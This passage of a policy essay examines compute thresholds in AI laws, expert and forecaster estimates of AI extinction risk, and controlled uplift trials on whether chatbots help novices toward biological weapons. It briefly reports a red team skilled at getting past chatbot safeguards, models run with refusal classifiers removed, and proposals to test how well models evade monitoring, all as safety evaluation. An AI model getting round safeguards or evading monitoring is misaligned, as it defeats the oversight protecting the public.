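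Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve it in various ways, together called post-training. The European legislators wanted to count both, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that stage and because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model, and Hooker warned that such loose definitions leave loopholes.

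However training is defined, a developer can get around a compute threshold by using a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Fenwick gives the example of a smaller model that is nearly as capable as the larger one but takes fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to remain appropriate. Better data and training methods have let small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters.

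Comparisons like this are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on parameters rather than operations. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. A small model can outperform a larger one partly because its developer used more compute to train it.

Hooker's stronger argument is that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Regulators have to examine too many models if it is too low, and it becomes "decorative" if it is too high. Hooker adds that harms researchers had already linked to size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, occur in models far below either threshold. She thinks governments should specify which future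 dangers they are concerned about.

Heim and Koessler accept many of these facts but think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They think regulators should use it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what safety measures a company has to take. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

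They also propose that regulators should demand less when relying on a cruder measure. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* takes a similar view. It calls Biden's threshold a plausible first draft because its basic purpose was to get a few leading companies to talk to the government, but argues that compute thresholds would probably be ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs. It also warns about training spread over several sites, which would be a particular problem for Biden's cluster threshold because that threshold covered only machines in a single data centre.

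If a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to do the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. The case for using a compute threshold as a first filter therefore depends on the threshold rarely missing the most capable models. In 2024 there was a good argument that it would catch them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler knew that better algorithms would weaken this pattern, but expected the change to be gradual enough for regulators to update the threshold.

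Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. The moving threshold wouldn't become outdated, but a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released. The index would be a better guide to danger than compute, but regulators could calculate it only for a finished model.

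### What the 2026 evidence shows

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used "considerably less". The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

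Biden's compute threshold was meant to identify frontier models, but three years later it would have missed some of them.

"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the threshold would still cover the largest models.

McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. As Heim and Koessler argued, a cloud provider with the records can easily verify compute, but this is evidently harder for people without them.

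Better algorithms explain much of the change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to about a sixth each year. If that rate had held since Biden's order in October 2023, performance that took 10²⁶ operations then would have taken about 10²⁵ after 15 months and about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, officials would have had to divide it by six every year.

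This calculation is rough because Ho and colleagues worked from benchmark scores, and the compute a model needs to be able to help somebody build a weapon may not fall at the same rate. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the figure after three years would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

Kaplan's post also suggests that pre-training loss is an incomplete guide to capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the company's o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. Kaplan used these comparisons to show the effect of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and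 receives rewards for success. The testers used different settings for different models, so small gaps in the scores may not mean much. Still, Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute looks much worse now than in 2024.

Loss can also fall without an equal gain in capability. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

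Users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it do more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A model as old as GPT-4, however, probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computation per question. Adding this computation to the training total wouldn't fix the problem, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

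As training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while still missing some of the most capable. Lowering it reduces the number missed but adds to the regulator's workload.

Hooker's criticism of the 10²⁶-operation threshold was right. The evidence against a 10²⁵ threshold is weaker, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still have used several times 10²⁵. The lower threshold could still work as Heim and Koessler's first filter if regulators keep revising it and can also examine models below it.

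### What newer laws count

Legislators have mostly kept compute and added other tests to it.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None for the interim reporting threshold |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The Commission can also use capability benchmarks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
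| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | 10²⁵ | |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | None | Spending of $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model |

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis from September. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

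According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Anthropic could therefore qualify as a frontier developer because of its largest model, but not have to publish a report for a smaller model that is below the threshold and performs nearly as well.

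McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the higher figure.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection of Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers. Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan disclosed that some frontier models had used less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations Sacks took as typical, which weakens the comparison. The concern about smaller developers is harder to dismiss. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers,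 because it trains its models more efficiently and more of them would newly fall under the rules, but Anthropic can afford compliance staff far more easily than a start-up can.

The Michigan bill uses two spending tests and no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The tests should cover large companies however efficiently they train their models, but they would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Without revision, they would also go out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because the same performance gets cheaper through better chips as well as better algorithms. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years.

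Testing capability directly would avoid these problems. Trump's June 2026 order relies on classified capability benchmarks, and Kaplan proposes that independent evaluators examine what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. But under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the Department of Technology should aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training. A capability test can't meet the last aim because there is no model to test at that stage.

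## Expert opinion, scenarios and forecasts

In 2023 governments had little direct evidence about catastrophic harm from AI, so they relied heavily on expert opinion. Officials learned of it through open letters, consultations and surveys, and forecasters tried to express it as probabilities.

### What experts told governments in 2023

The open letter of March 2023 called for laboratories to pause for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a less specific, one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and over 100 professors of AI.

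The statement contains no date, mechanism or probability, so both someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand and someone who thought it was one in two could sign it. It is good evidence that many leading people in the field were worried, but weak evidence of how likely extinction was.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, reported that many experts thought the likelihood of losing control of AI was very low, and it called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". The paper said that it focused on evidence for risks, so it is not a balanced estimate. Officials also drew on intelligence assessments, according to a government press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023).

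The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Their predictions for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office noted that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in AGI, and that independent experts generally couldn't inspect the models.

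The officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an extinction threat from future models. That is a very low bar, because nobody can rule out many of the dangers that governments ignore. The officials added that many experts saw few plausible routes to extinction. The finding is a reason to investigate the threat but would be a poor reason to ban anything.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement, then told the public not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act even if the risk was unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious and AI developers themselves had given such striking warnings. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, on top of £100 million already committed to a taskforce, and proposed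 the expert panel that led to the International AI Safety Report. But he refused to "rush to regulate", partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Four days later, Biden gave companies a legal duty to report. The two leaders had heard much the same expert opinion, but it didn't settle whether governments should impose legal duties on companies.

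### How the British scenarios worked

Officials can also plan for an uncertain future by imagining several versions of it. These scenarios don't have to assume that the world will stay broadly the same, whereas forecasts that rely on past trends do, as the UK government explains in a case study of its planning methods.

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, built its AI scenarios from five factors that it considered both important and highly uncertain. Its staff held workshops with experts and combined the results with "general morphological analysis", a method for working out which values of several variables could plausibly occur together. They then wrote a story about events up to 2030 for each of five combinations. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores them from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

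| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

GO-Science did not assign probabilities to these scenarios, and they can't be worked out from the exercise. Giving each a one-in-five chance would be a mistake because the scenarios don't cover all the possibilities. Five factors on a five-point scale allow 3,125 combinations. All five scenarios contain serious problems, but this doesn't mean that AI will probably go badly. GO-Science deliberately left out mostly favourable futures and any new action by the British government to give officials difficult conditions in which to test their policies.

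Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a shortage of chips slows the big laboratories, and well-known developers leave them for open-source projects. Those projects then produce highly autonomous agents, which terrorists try to use to develop biological weapons. If each of these four events had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be one in 16.

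GO-Science also showed the scenarios to members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. It acknowledged that the scenarios' design had probably contributed to this, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them.

Scenarios are useful for testing a policy. The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* recommends an exercise of about two hours in which up to 16 people divide into groups. Each group imagines that one scenario has come true, then decides whether a policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. A reporting duty for companies with huge computing clusters would probably work in the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", where a few large companies control the best systems, but it would miss much of the misuse in the "Wild West" scenario, where developers of all sizes operate from many countries. Officials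 can learn from the exercise whether a rule would reduce harm in a given scenario, but not whether that scenario will happen.

### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys produce probabilities. In *Frontier AI*, British officials cited three surveys of machine-learning researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents. The largest was the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

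AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent, but the added wording apparently doubled the median estimate.

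Only 17 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. If half of those participants put the risk at 5 per cent or more, they made up 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. The views of the other 83 per cent are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 8.5 to 91.5 per cent, though it is probably far from either extreme. The UK government noted that checks for bias in the two earlier surveys, which had response rates of about 20 per cent, found none that was significant. Those checks could cover only measured characteristics, however, and worry about AI may itself affect who replies.

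AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The median answers on extinction were again 5 and 10 per cent, but respondents now saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers. Others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. They give these estimates of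 the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument, with money for anyone who persuaded others, changed few minds.

The gap between the medians could determine whether a government spends anything on AI safety. Under the central assumptions of Jones's model, such spending stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction falls below about a third of a per cent over ten years. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's medians come to about 0.4 per cent a decade for the AI experts and about 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters. Some spending would therefore be worthwhile at the experts' median, but none at the superforecasters'.

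### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't use either group's figures. They have no objection to extinction forecasts as research, and they largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their argument is about what a government needs before it restricts people's freedom:

1. A liberal government shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it has to be able to justify any probability it acts on.
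2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable model or a good record of similar forecasts.
3. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past cases.
4. There is no reliable model.
5. Nobody has a relevant record.
6. Governments therefore can't justify restrictions with these probabilities.

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases, such as a motor insurer's records, a reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction,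 but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology. The lack of a reference class therefore doesn't support the view that the risk is negligible.

Scientists have a good model of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

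A mathematical argument suggests that track records are a poor guide to accuracy on rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below a small minimum, ε, their forecasts differ only on rare events, and only slightly. Chance therefore affects their scores much more than this difference does. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy. With a minimum of 1 per cent, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

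These figures overstate the difficulty, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Researchers could also ask only about rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is only about 5 per cent. If none happened, that would suggest the estimates were too high. But a good record on rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI, so the fifth premise still stands.

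Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants restrictions.

### Replies

Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who give probabilities can be held to account, because others can track who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's models, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction, which nobody could score if they came true.

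A harder problem is that officials who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide. Rejecting a rule implies a probability below its break-even point, just as adopting it implies one above. Sunstein's objection to treating these implied probabilities as reasons applies equally to both choices.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works well for light measures such as reporting. It doesn't help with restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download, which are their own example of a burdensome measure. Such restrictions waste the benefits of open models if the risk is negligible, but if it is high, allowing a release may cause irreversible harm. To choose, officials need some view of how likely the harm is.

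They also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Much of the disagreement is over what the government has to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor treat permission as the default and ask the government to justify any restriction. Someone who might be endangered by a released model could equally ask the government to justify exposing them to that danger. Better forecasts wouldn't settle which justification the government owes.

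Another reader's point supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Officials choosing a policy need to know how much it would reduce the risk, and they can't get that from a probability of extinction. For asteroids, they can compare the natural risk with the risk after a deflection attempt. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, even without a safety law. Even an accurate probability would therefore not support the third claim in the chain of justification, that the rule reduces the harm.

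### Forecasts since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because people can check them within a few years. But they warn that the definitions matter. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In that question, parity meant performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which falls far short of replacing human workers.

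In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term forecasts from its tournament. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by July 2025, and subject experts had given them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard that month. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if governments trusted any forecasts, they should prefer those of the superforecasters, which would have been bad advice on the speed of AI progress. The result is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the Institute found little connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

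The Institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts and repeatedly asks them about topics such as AI's use at work and its electricity use. This is much closer to the kind of forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Some forecasts now predict advanced AI much sooner than earlier ones did. In 2023 the UK government reported that surveys since 2011 had put an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecast in the update now has AI that can replace the best human AI researchers arriving in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date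 for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is narrow evidence for such a large claim. One merit of the forecasts is that everyone will soon know whether they were right. They concern capabilities and do almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about harms. They still matter for timing, because if they are correct, a law that takes two years to come into force would arrive too late.

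### The dispute over advisers

Critics of the 2023 policies argue that governments listened to an unrepresentative group of people, many with ties to AI companies or to donors worried about extinction.

The UK government thanked 50 named people for their help with its paper on future risks. Fifteen worked for companies that develop AI, seven of them at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The other 35 included specialists in medicine, law, robotics and ethics. Sunak said that companies had given Britain "privileged access" to their models, so the government depended on the goodwill of the firms it was assessing.

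Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in US congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. In December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

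The claim that these connections changed what governments did is an inference. It is reasonable for details of policy, because people who draft a document usually influence its contents. It is weaker as an explanation of why governments took catastrophic risk seriously at all, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them, and ministers who are already worried tend to seek out advisers who share the worry. Trump returned to office determined to undo Biden's approach, yet by June 2026 he had set up his own scheme for examining frontier models, after Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous to release.

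The charge doesn't fully fit the British case either. The eight reviewers of the UK government's discussion paper included Paul Christiano, who takes the possibility of an AI takeover very seriously, but also Narayanan and Hooker, two of the best-known critics of policies inspired by such fears. The reviewers only commented on drafts, so officials may not have taken their advice. Researchers could test some of the paper's claims, so those claims didn't depend on whom the officials trusted. On biological weapons, for example, officials admitted that no study had yet established whether AI gave people anything they couldn't get from a web search.

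## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harm

To find out whether a chatbot gives a would-be attacker anything that a web search doesn't, researchers have to compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't. They call these experiments uplift trials, where uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already have.

### How an uplift trial works

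Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers of concern, such as novices who know a little biology, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

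Suppose that 30 out of 100 people with a chatbot write a workable plan for an attack. If 28 out of 100 people without one also do so, the uplift is two percentage points and the chatbot made almost no difference. If only five do, the uplift is 25 points. Someone who tested only the people with chatbots would see 30 successes in both cases, so they couldn't measure the uplift. A transcript of a chatbot giving alarming answers doesn't show uplift either, because the same answers may be on Wikipedia.

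Researchers cannot ethically let participants carry out an attack, so they measure a substitute, such as the accuracy of written answers, the quality of a plan, or success at harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. A written plan is the easiest to test but leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do.

### Marginal risk

Uplift is one part of a broader idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for assessing it in open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which might apply to biological weapons as follows:

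1. Specify the threat, for example a novice who uses a downloaded model to try to make a known virus.
2. Analyse the existing risk, meaning what that person could do with search engines and textbooks.
3. Analyse the existing defences, such as the checks that DNA-synthesis companies make on orders.
4. Present evidence of how much the open model adds to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
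6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

An uplift trial provides evidence for the fourth step and, through its comparison group, some evidence for the second. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Many disputes had arisen because researchers studied different steps under different assumptions.

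The answer also depends on what counts as existing technology. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This test is reasonable for a single release but could mislead over a series. If each of five models makes attackers 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single increase looks dramatic, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 report on the model's tests, avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. This fixed baseline shows how far the danger has grown, but a government that wants to know what it would gain by stopping the next release has to compare that release with the tools available at the time.

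### The evidence behind the 2023 warnings

In theory, a chatbot might give people planning a biological attack the knowledge that past attackers lacked. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attack failed because its members didn't understand the bacterium they were using. Biden set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other models, which suggests that he took the danger seriously.

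The practical evidence was thin. In a 2023 classroom exercise by Emily Soice and colleagues, chatbots gave non-scientists information that could help with both legitimate research and weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that the exercise had no control group. Testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had also obtained worrying answers from their companies' models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that such answers did not show whether the models made the information any more accessible than the internet did.

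In October 2023, RAND suggested in a preliminary report that language models "could assist" in planning a biological attack. According to DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the report oversimplified what making a biological weapon involves.

These demonstrations established that models would discuss dangerous biology, which is a claim about capability. They said almost nothing about uplift.

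### The first trials

Mouton and colleagues at RAND published the results of a controlled exercise in early 2024. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. Experts then scored the plans for viability from 1 to 9.

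Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference of −0.22 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The published figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the models might have made plans noticeably worse or somewhat better. No plan was a sound basis for an attack.

Three further teams all had access to a model. Two of them knew little about biology or AI, and they got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third was made up of experts in getting past chatbots' safeguards and got the highest score, but its members said they owed their success on the biology mainly to reading academic papers. The make-up of a team apparently mattered more than whether it had AI, and with so few teams, differences between them could easily hide a real effect of AI.

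OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. All participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of 10.

| Average gain with GPT-4 | Biologists | Students |
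|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so comparing their gains with those of the beginners isn't a fair test of whether AI helps experts more.

OpenAI called the result of its study "at most a mild uplift", whereas Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned policymakers against treating either study as conclusive. He was right, particularly about RAND's, because twelve teams are too few to support such a firm conclusion. OpenAI admitted that its study could detect only very large effects.

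### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written tests. One model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems, while virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. Nobody knew whether models that scored well on tests would be of practical help to a beginner.

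*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines.

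The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

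The participants' behaviour helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a beginner would struggle to notice such errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

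Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a real attacker could spend longer learning. The study can't establish whether its results overstate or understate the danger.

### Computer tasks and developers' own trials

AI has given beginners much more help with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience did longer computing tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.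 Ten people is a small sample, even if they answer many questions. The contrast with the laboratory trial is still plausible, because people can copy an answer from a chatbot but can't get the manual skill for laboratory work that way.

Developers have run few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. That trial compared groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined this trial with other tests and concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic therefore released the model with stronger safeguards.

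In its April 2026 trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
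| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

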